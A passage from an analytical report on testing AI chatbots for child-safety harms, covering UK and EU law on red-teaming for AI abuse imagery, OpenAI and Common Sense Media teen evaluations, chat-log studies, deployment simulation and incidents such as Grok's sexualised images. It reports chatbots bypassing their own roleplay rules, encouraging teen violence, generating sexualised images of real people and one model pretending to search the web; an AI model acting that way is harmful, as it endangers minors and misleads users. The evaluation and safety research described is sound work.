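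Some of the offences on the act's list can apply to text, such as possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item with advice on abusing children sexually. A chatbot's written answer could be covered, so a British tester can't assume that text-only tests are legally safe.

The act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed or adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not in force when the testing provisions took effect. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. Authorised testers could examine such tools under the same defence.

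EU countries base their criminal law in this area on a 2011 directive that covers visual material, including realistic images of children who do not exist. The directive applies to conduct "without right", and its preamble allows but does not require countries to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, so a developer with staff in several EU countries has to check the law in each. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a revision that would cover AI-generated material more clearly. The AI Act's red-teaming requirement is aimed mainly at other harms and doesn't establish whether this testing is legal.

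### Testing without making the images

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, writes in AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". Each of these answers only part of the question:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only tests | Whether a model writes sexual content about children | Whether an image generator in the same product would draw it |
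| Refusal and recognition checks | Whether a model refuses or flags a request | What the product would generate if a request got through |
| Component tests | Whether an image model can draw children and, separately, nude adults | Whether it would combine the two, and whether its safeguards would stop it |
| Matching | Whether a dataset or an output contains catalogued abuse images | Whether it contains new ones |
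| Classifiers | Whether an output looks like abuse material | How many new kinds of image the classifier misses |
| Work with authorised bodies | How well a classifier does on real abuse material | Why it failed, if the developer cannot look at the images |

A developer can run a recognition check without creating any images by disconnecting the image generator and recording only whether the chatbot would have passed the request on. This works for requests that are recognisably about abuse. However, Mithani warns that models for the general public may also produce abuse images inadvertently, and this check can't catch those that result from innocent requests.

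Component tests rely on the argument that a model able to draw both children and nude adults can probably combine the two into a sexual image of a child. The argument comes from Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. The experiment on drawing a child wearing glasses applied the same idea to a harmless combination. Component tests are a sensible way to decide which models need safeguards but a poor way to test those safeguards, because two image generators may have the same component abilities while only one has a filter that blocks the combination.

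Matching images against catalogues of known material is useful for cleaning training data, as the search of LAION-5B showed, but much less useful for checking what a model generates, because a newly generated picture is not in any catalogue.

Classifiers can flag new images, but developers need illegal images to train and check these classifiers. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review abuse material. The only group with federal authorisation in the US is NCMEC, the clearing house for reports of such material. Thorn's engineers therefore can't find a failure, change the model and test it again on their own, as an ordinary developer can in a day. Rust-Smith added that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

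*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the industry group the Tech Coalition, advises testers to copy how offenders behave while staying within the law. These goals are often compatible for text, but they conflict for images because offenders have no reason to stop before the model produces an illegal picture.

### The Safety by Design commitments

In 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with responsible technology, led Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments on how companies develop, release and maintain generative AI. The commitments include red teaming for AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which Thorn considers one of the most significant steps a developer can take. Signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Civitai, a website for sharing image models.

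These companies have therefore promised testing that the law partly prevents. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company has not detailed its approach. Few other companies discuss the subject publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences. This silence makes it hard to check whether a company that says it follows the principles runs thousands of careful text tests or almost none.

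AISI and Thorn have since published a more practical safety protocol for developers and websites that host models. It includes ways to reduce the risk that people adapt a released model to produce abuse images. The protocol lists reliably detecting CSAM in model outputs as an unsolved problem, which is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on an automated judge.

### Should testers get a safe harbour?

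Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM that recommended a federal safe harbour. She argues that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders try whatever they like. If developers can't test a model properly, they release it with weaknesses that offenders may be the first to find. The UK government similarly argues that without direct tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

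Pfefferkorn repeated the proposal in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after the Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of people without their consent. She called for immediate congressional hearings, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Riana Pfefferkorn*. In a passage in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that the law doesn't properly distinguish good-faith testers from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing rigorously.

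A safe harbour would help less with models that people can download. Pfefferkorn noted in an earlier paper that people can generate realistic explicit images on ordinary consumer hardware, and many abuse images come from open models. Prosecutors say Anderegg added components to Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, so a test of the original model might not have revealed what he could do with it. AISI accepts that checks before release can't fully prevent this kind of misuse. The benefit is clearest for hosted products such as chatbots, because a developer who finds a weakness can still change the model or its filters for every user.

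The main worry about a safe harbour is that offenders could use it as cover by posing as safety workers. Even with honest testers, more people would handle abuse material and more copies could leak. Generated images can also harm real people. The UK government describes a web page with links to AI models that imitated 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Anyone who tested one of those models directly could create new abuse images of a victim who had not agreed to the test.

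Pfefferkorn has also met a political objection in Congress that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. This argument is weaker, because testing costs money and the present law gives companies a respectable reason not to do it.

She proposes to keep offenders out by limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. That would be simple to run, but it would exclude most independent researchers, and an offender could still get a job at an AI company. The British scheme deals with impostors more directly because the government chooses the testers and can withdraw permission. But AISI expects only a small number of organisations to qualify.

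Other options don't need a new law. The US Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. An executive order could do something similar. A later administration could withdraw either one, so they are an unreliable basis for a testing programme. The department could also reach private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

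For images, the British approach seems the better compromise, because a few well-supervised teams could test the most widely used models and a single dishonest tester could do a great deal of damage. Text-only tests are easier to open to more people because they produce no images of anyone.

The UK change permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know how its model behaves can choose not to apply for permission. *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said that testing should be mandatory.

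### The strain on testers

Viewing child abuse material causes well-documented psychological harm to content moderators and police officers, and red teamers face the same risk. Reading hundreds of written descriptions can also be distressing. The UK government has promised that a group of experts will help design safeguards against leaks and support for authorised testers.

Concern for testers also affects what gets tested, as it probably did when Anthropic let its crowdworkers avoid upsetting topics. Developers can have a language model write the attacks and a classifier judge the results, so that people see only the few cases the classifier is unsure about. But the classifier may be confident and wrong about other cases, and nobody would review those. To measure these errors, someone also has to check a random sample of the outputs, and that person needs legal permission if the outputs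 are images.

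## Tests of what under-18 users are shown

Testing what a chatbot writes for minors raises fewer legal problems than testing for sexual images of children. An adult can usually pose as a 13-year-old, ask for a gory story and keep the result. But the right response depends on the reader's age, which may be unknown, so testers have to check how a product identifies minors as well as what it writes for them.

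### How a product treats minors differently

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have four parts, and each can fail while the others work:

| Part | How it works in ChatGPT | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Users state their age at sign-up, and software tries to predict which accounts belong to minors | A child gives a false birth date and the software doesn't notice |
| Model rules | OpenAI trains the model to be stricter with users it believes are under 18 | The model writes the scene anyway |
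| Filters | A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off | The filter misses a violent passage |
| Parental settings | Parents who link accounts can block certain hours and receive some alerts | Nobody links the accounts, or the teenager unlinks them |

PBS reported earlier that new ChatGPT users only had to enter a birth date showing they were at least 13. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would also predict users' ages from how old their account is, when and how they use it, what they talk about and what age they give. Adults the software mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside identity service.

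OpenAI points out that filters depend on clear definitions of harmful content, which developers find hard to write. Parental settings probably do the least about gore. Their alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violent activity and eating disorders, so a parent would have no reason to expect an alert when a child reads a gruesome story.

A simple formula shows why the age check matters so much. Let d be the share of minors' conversations that have the teen protections switched on, t the failure rate in those conversations, and a the failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate for minors is then

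H = d × t + (1 − d) × a

Suppose the protections are on in 80 percent of minors' conversations, and the chatbot fails 1 percent of the time with them and 10 percent without. The overall failure rate is then 2.8 percent, and about 70 percent of the failures happen in conversations where the protections are off. A developer who tests only teen accounts would measure a 1 percent failure rate and miss the failures that occur when the protections are off.

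### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (6 August 2026) includes the company's first dedicated under-18 evaluations. OpenAI measured how well each model followed the rules for teenage users on some of the most difficult examples from real use, including adversarial ones. It ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings because most people use them that way.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
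|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 70.5% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.7% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 92.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 95.8% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 78.9% | 86.5% | 83.2% | 87.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a quarter as often as the original GPT-5.5 Instant on sexual content and three-fifths as often on gore. Most of that improvement came before GPT-5.6. The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 86.5 percent on gore, 0.7 percentage points below Sol.

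OpenAI warns that these scores, like those from its general tests, do not measure how often the models fail in typical use. It also reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions. That is surprising for eating disorders, where Sol scored 17 points higher than the June update, a gap that would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent prompts.

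The test seems to have been bigger than that, because scores of 63.5 and 63.7 percent can't both come from fewer than 334 responses if each response counts equally. OpenAI may have collected several responses to each of a small number of prompts, which would allow such precise scores without adding much independent evidence, or its statement about significance may not apply to every comparison in the table. In either case, the improvement on gore is less certain than it appears from the scores.

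The teen gore test also gives different results from the general one. In the same report, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the June update on the general gore test but slightly better on the teen test. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that does worse than its predecessor on one test also does worse on the other.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, with smaller ones in gore and sexual content. OpenAI had built its teen rules into Astra's later training and says this makes the model apply them more consistently. GPT-6 Sol also beat its predecessor in all six categories. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna beat its predecessor in five, and its decline in the sixth, self-harm, was not statistically significant.

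OpenAI ran the September tests with its under-18 protections in place, but it described the August tests as measuring model behaviour, so the August scores are not a reliable baseline for judging how much Astra improved. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from late October, still has a section on users under 18.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers prohibit roleplay in which the chatbot acts out violence in the first person, even if the violence isn't graphic, but none of the six categories is violent roleplay.

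### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the full results of the assessment by its Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teen mode on 18 August and half afterwards. Before the launch, they used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to 17-year-olds without one. Afterwards, they added free accounts and other ages. They mostly kept the default settings.

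Much of the testing concerned mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts in advance and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. Another 168 prompts covered friendship, identity and other parts of growing up. The testers also covered homework, parental alerts and age prediction.

The protections against explicit sexual content held, and ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch. Testers had more success with indirect prompts. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as if it were the teenager's partner.

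Before the launch, ChatGPT offered some crisis resource in 77 percent of the cases that needed one, compared with 74 percent afterwards. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, but the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent.

There is much less evidence on violent content. In one test, ChatGPT declined to roleplay a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then immediately began narrating it. In another, on an account registered to a 17-year-old, it said it would keep a shooting at a carnival "non-graphic", then played the role of a father getting his daughter to safety. Both responses broke OpenAI's rule on violent roleplay, which testers had already bypassed before the launch.

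Common Sense Media describes these scenes without giving a failure rate for violent content, so they show that the rule can fail but not how often. Neither scene is gory as described, so the assessment provides useful evidence about roleplay but almost none about whether ChatGPT shows gore to teenagers.

Violence also had little to do with the overall rating of "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media gives special weight to five severe harms, which it calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing delusional beliefs. ChatGPT missed the group's 95 percent pass mark for recognising a crisis in three of these areas, which was enough for the worst rating on child safety, however well it handled gore.

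Common Sense Media acknowledges limits to the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause the differences. The group did not measure how often its raters agreed with one another, and it did not test image generation or voice. It let OpenAI check a draft for errors. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it takes money from industry, including makers of some products it reviews, but says it has full editorial independence.

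### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI told Axios that the testing does not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports three specific objections, which differ in strength.

Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and triggered no parental alerts. OpenAI says that much of this happened before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. It may explain many of them, and parents would benefit from knowing about it.

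Using accounts registered to 19-year-olds, Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts discussing locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. No adult-registered account switched to the teen mode, but the test lasted only seven days, and OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks.

A seven-day test can't show that the accounts would never have switched. Still, a child who has said she is 13 could spend two weeks without the full protections. OpenAI says it adds some weaker protections in the meantime and looks for several signals instead of relying on a stated age. This has some merit because adults also write in the voice of teenagers, and switching accounts at the first mention of being 13 would misclassify some of them. But failing to switch a child's account can expose the child to material the rules are meant to block, which is worse than making an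 adult go through an identity check. It therefore seems better to apply the stricter content rules first and settle the account's status later.

OpenAI's last objection is that its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the same period. That increase is consistent with the decline Common Sense Media measured, because the total can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or discuss a crisis, even if each prompt is less likely to produce a hotline number. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often comparable conversations produced a hotline number before and after the launch.

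### Other tests with simulated teenagers

The campaign group found that 41 percent of ChatGPT's responses to simulated 13-year-olds were harmful, based on a smaller test in which 49 of 120 first answers failed. For similar prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 32 to 50 percent. That is enough to show a serious weakness on those prompts, but the sample is too small to estimate a separate rate for each harm.

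*Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Fail to Prevent Teen Violence Discussions* (Hart) reports that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten popular chatbots with scenarios in which teenagers discussed violent acts such as school shootings. Most of the chatbots missed the warning signs, and some offered encouragement. Only Anthropic's Claude reliably shut the conversations down. Meta has reportedly also tested rival chatbots using fake teen accounts.

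The CNN investigation tested whether chatbots would discourage an attacker, not whether they show young readers graphic violence. OpenAI's latest restrictions also concern attacks. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company will cut the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives to under-18s. That could make an attack harder to plan, but it would not change how graphic the violence in a horror story is.

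### Why the results can all be right

OpenAI reports that its models are getting better with teenagers, while Common Sense Media wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT, but their measurements conflict less than their conclusions do.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media differ most in what they count as a failure. Suppose a teenager describes making herself vomit, and ChatGPT refuses to give tips, explains the danger and tells her to talk to her mother. OpenAI's judge may well pass that response because it contains nothing harmful. Common Sense Media would count it as a missed referral if the psychiatrists had decided that the prompt called for a hotline or a professional. Its clinical reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT wrote about mental health to be sound, even though none of ChatGPT's responses on eating disorders named a hotline.

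OpenAI takes its test prompts from real traffic, while Common Sense Media writes prompts that imitate young people and adds industry benchmarks, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Common Sense Media's tests can therefore reveal problems that OpenAI was not looking for, such as alerts that never reach parents.

A model can improve on earlier ones and still fall short of a fixed pass mark. OpenAI gives no pass mark for its under-18 evaluations and instead compares each model with earlier ones. A score of 87.2 percent on gore is good by that comparison but would fail a pass mark of 95 percent, while the 97.1 percent score on sexual content would pass. That mark would be harsh, since OpenAI's prompts are deliberately difficult.

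Then there is the unit of measurement. If 99 percent of a chatbot's responses are acceptable and its failures are independent, a conversation of 50 responses has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one failure:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A developer that counts responses would report 1 percent, while an outside group that counts conversations would report 39 percent. Real failures tend to cluster in certain conversations, so the outside group's figure would usually be lower, but the gap could still be wide. Counting conversations is probably better for violent roleplay, because a scene can become graphic gradually.

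Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in account settings. OpenAI's September scores apply to a model with its teen protections in place, while Common Sense Media also tested accounts on which those protections never switched on. In the earlier formula, OpenAI measured t, and the age-prediction test concerned d.

### Benchmarks for children

Benchmarks written for children let testers put the same questions to many models. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, built KID-Bench, a set of realistic questions from children aged 7 to 11 in ten categories. They asked the questions in three ways: with no sign of the user's age, with hints that a child was speaking, and with the age stated in the instructions.

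Hints raised the models' scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. *MinorBench* (2025) similarly reports that safety scores rose sharply only when the instructions said the child was 12. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek's R1, did consistently worse than ordinary models, though both are now old.

These results are mildly reassuring about children who register as adults. Even if the account never switches, a model may answer more carefully when a child's messages reveal her age, as ChatGPT seems to have done in Common Sense Media's test. She would still lack the filters and parental settings, and a message that only asks for a horror story is unlikely to reveal her age.

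Longer conversations weaken the protection. Arif and colleagues had a language model play the child over several turns and found that the quality of responses fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale. They also found that safety varied across languages and countries, which neither OpenAI's published scores nor Common Sense Media's US-based tests would show.

The benchmarks are weaker on violence. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025) contains 200 adversarial prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. The prompts come from existing red-team collections such as HarmBench, which researchers wrote with adults in mind, so the benchmark can have the same gaps. If a tenth of the prompts concerned violence, each age group would have only about ten, too few for a precise score.

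If KORA's 26 risks each had the same number of tests, its broad violence category would get only about 4 percent of the tests. The harder cases in *MinorBench* concern physical danger more than depictions of violence. In one, a child wants to tie a rope to a dog's collar and be pulled along on a skateboard. This is sensible to test, because the stunt is more likely to injure a child than a story is, but it doesn't give the developer a precise score for gore.

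### Does violent text harm young readers?

Very little direct evidence exists on how violent text from a chatbot affects minors. The best-known legal case, a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI described by PBS, alleges an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot, not exposure to gore.

Research on other media offers some guidance, but much of it is about video games and television. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial aggression. In 2019, Przybylski and Weinstein, who published their analysis plan in advance, found no such link among about 1,000 British teenagers. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that violent games have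 a small but reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there was too little evidence to blame them for violent crime.

A few experiments have tested the effects of reading about aggression. In *Backbiting and bloodshed in books* (2012), Coyne and colleagues had university students read a story containing either physical aggression or social aggression, such as spreading rumours. Those who read about physical aggression behaved more aggressively in a laboratory task soon afterwards. This suggests that text alone can affect behaviour in the short term, but the readers were adults and the experiment could not show whether the effect lasted.

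Fear may be a more relevant harm than aggression, especially for younger children. When Harrison and Cantor surveyed American students for *Tales from the Screen* (1999), about 90 percent remembered a film or programme from childhood or adolescence that had continued to frighten them after they stopped watching. Such memories can be inaccurate, and the survey didn't measure what proportion of frightening programmes had this effect. But the results suggest that an upsetting scene can have a lasting effect on a child who never becomes more aggressive.

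It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Text has no pictures or sound, readers can stop at any time, and schools assign novels with violent scenes to teenagers. But a chatbot can put the child in the story, respond to every message and make each scene more graphic than the last. That makes violent roleplay more like a game than a book, which is a reasonable basis for OpenAI's separate rule. Researchers would still need to test the comparison directly.

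The evidence for protecting a 13-year-old from graphic scenes she didn't ask for is stronger than the evidence for stopping a 17-year-old from writing a war story. OpenAI's under-18 scores combine all teenagers, and Common Sense Media detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A more informative gore test would report results by age and record whether the user had asked for graphic detail.

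## Records of real use and incidents

Developers need to know what ordinary users ask for and how often the replies go wrong. Logs of real conversations and reports of public incidents help, but developers can learn much less from them about personal data and minors than about sexual content.

### Requests in public chat logs

The best-known public logs come from websites where researchers offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. The researchers ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool and counted a conversation as potentially harmful if the tool flagged any message from the user or the model.

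The tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5 percent. Of these, 62 percent had a flag for sexual content, 39 percent for harassment, 17 percent for violence, 7 percent for hate and 2 percent for self-harm. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a conversation could have several flags.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this log in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* to study how models refuse requests. They kept 19,829 single-message English prompts that both OpenAI's tool and Meta's Llama Guard 3 had classed as unsafe. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation made up so much of the pool that the researchers had to cap each category when sampling. The log's original breakdown had no separate figure for sexual content about children, so the study adds evidence that people ask chatbots for it.

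The filters also shaped this result. OpenAI's tool had no category for privacy, fraud or weapons. It would probably not have flagged a polite request for a stranger's home address, and the researchers would then have dropped the prompt even if Llama Guard had flagged it. Llama Guard has no category for harassment and may have classified much of it as hate.

A second log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 percent of user messages, 88.51 percent of them as sexual. Before publication, the researchers removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, while Zheng and colleagues had tried to remove whole conversations that contained them. Both teams were right to protect their users, but the removals also deleted most of the evidence about personal data.

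The percentages for other harms are probably too low, because classifiers miss things. Zhao and colleagues also used a second classifier, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12 percent of user messages. Only 3.73 percent had flags from both. If the two tools made independent mistakes and never raised false alarms, one could estimate the true share as

8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%

Neither assumption behind the 13.2 percent figure quite holds. The tools probably catch many of the same obvious cases, which would make the figure too low, while false alarms would make it too high. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

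### The people behind the logs

The share of harmful messages depends heavily on where the conversations come from. The next table gives the share of user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in four logs. The third figure comes from *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations on five chatbot platforms, and the others come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Log | Source of conversations | User messages flagged |
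|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users chose to share them | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free research site without registration | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | Users chose to share them | 2.9% |
| WildChat | Free research site without registration | 6.05% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that requires an account. Forum users had also passed around links to the chatbot, and its host, Hugging Face, is popular mainly with programmers. People who share a conversation publicly, by contrast, are likely to leave out anything embarrassing.

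A few enthusiasts can also have a large effect on these logs. The most common jailbreak in WildChat, a prompt for writing explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times but came from 211 people, about 0.1 percent of users. In the LMSYS log, 23 percent of conversations with the model Vicuna-33B included a flagged user message, compared with 3 percent for the smaller Vicuna-13B, the default for much of the site's traffic. People looking for sexual roleplay may have found that the larger model was good at it and come back. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts that someone may have submitted with a script.

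Neither log includes users' ages, so nobody can use them to measure what minors asked for or saw. They are a good source of realistic prompts, especially for sexual content, but they don't reliably show how common each harm is among users of a commercial chatbot.

### Simulating a release

OpenAI has a much more representative source in ChatGPT's own traffic. Since 2026 it has used a method called *deployment simulation*, which replays past conversations with a model that it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

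1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removes identifying information and excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not already tracking.
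4. A language model acting as judge checks each reply against a fixed list of categories. The share of replies it labels as violations becomes the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same judge on real replies and compares the rates.

The researchers measure accuracy with a ratio:

error = max(forecast rate / actual rate, actual rate / forecast rate)

An error of 1 means a perfect forecast, and an error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual rate.

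This method estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, whereas OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from difficult cases. The researchers applied it to four Thinking models and 20 categories of misbehaviour, none of which concerns personal data. The table gives violations per 100,000 replies for the categories closest to the three harms.

| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content about children | Graphic violence |
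|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, measured | 69.4 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.1, measured | 53.0 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2, measured | 88.7 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 92.1 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.4, measured | 110.2 | 12.3 | 13.7 |

Sexual content about children was about five times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5. The exact ratio is uncertain because the GPT-5 rate, 2.4 per 100,000 conversations, comes from a sample of about 200,000, which implies only about five violations. Users may also have changed what they asked for. A developer should still investigate an increase like this, which would be hard to notice from benchmark scores that mostly stayed above 90 percent.

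The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all too low, with errors of 1.2 for sexual content, 1.6 for sexual content about children and 1.2 for graphic violence. The team finalised them after the model's release but before looking at the results. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed substantially. Among the 13 disallowed-content rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly for 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods predicted a decrease but the measured rate rose by two-thirds.

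### The GPT-5.6 forecast

In July 2026, OpenAI published a forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07 percent of replies, up from 0.05 percent for GPT-5.5. That would mean roughly 200,000 more violations in every billion replies, before any filters outside the model. OpenAI judged the rate low enough to release the model.

The evidence for an increase is moderate. OpenAI used a 10 percent significance threshold and did not adjust for testing many categories. At that threshold, ten comparisons between identical models would produce about one false alarm on average.

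On the difficult prompts, by contrast, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content and much worse on gore. The simulation found no significant change in gore. The two results are compatible because a model can get worse at handling unusually gruesome requests without producing noticeably more gore in everyday conversations. A developer who relied on only one of these tests would have worried about the wrong thing or missed a possible problem.

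OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 for the GPT-5.6 simulation, but that figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's past traffic. It measures how faithfully OpenAI can reproduce a model it has already released and excludes the error that arises when people use a new model differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 for forecasts across several releases.

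The forecasting method is weakest for rare harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and errors were larger in categories with few violations. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, which involved using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, the forecast was 21 times too low. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the real product.

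### Personal data and minors in the simulation

OpenAI could add a category for personal data, but the current method would test it poorly. The method removes identifying information from the conversations, and with it much of what an assistant could leak. It also excludes attached files, which leaves out many of the documents where people keep private details.

Minors are easier to include because OpenAI already predicts which accounts belong to them, although the published results do not separate users by age. OpenAI could replay a sample of minors' conversations with the teen protections switched on and report a separate rate for gore. That rate would estimate how often teenagers see violent material, which the scores from its under-18 evaluations do not.

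Outside researchers can try a version of the method without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. Their average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic, and they identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time with WildChat. WildChat is therefore more useful than one might expect given its unusual users, at least for OpenAI's chatbots.

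### Private conversations in public

Some of the best-known privacy failures came mainly from the systems around a model rather than from what it wrote. On 20 March 2023, a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said a few days later that the bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, for 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

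No test of the model could have found this, because the fault was in the system that stored and retrieved users' data. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, from the same month, discussed privacy mainly in terms of what the model might reveal or help someone find out. After the incident, OpenAI added checks that the data matched the user who requested it. In April 2023 it also began paying outsiders to report security flaws, but the programme excluded reports of harmful model output.

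In July 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some with details of people's health and relationships. Users had created links to share the conversations and ticked a box that let search engines find them, apparently often without understanding what that meant. OpenAI removed the option within days. To catch the problem before release, it needed to study whether ordinary users understood the box, because harmful prompts test only how the model responds.

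### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began flooding the account with requests to alter real photographs of women and children, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). They asked Grok to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

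The *New York Times* estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it had posted about three million sexualised images. The second figure is higher partly because it also counts images of men and children and covers 11 days.

The center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the center's estimate that 23,000 of the 4.6 million were sexualised images of children. That implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about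 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes about the ages of the people shown could widen this range.

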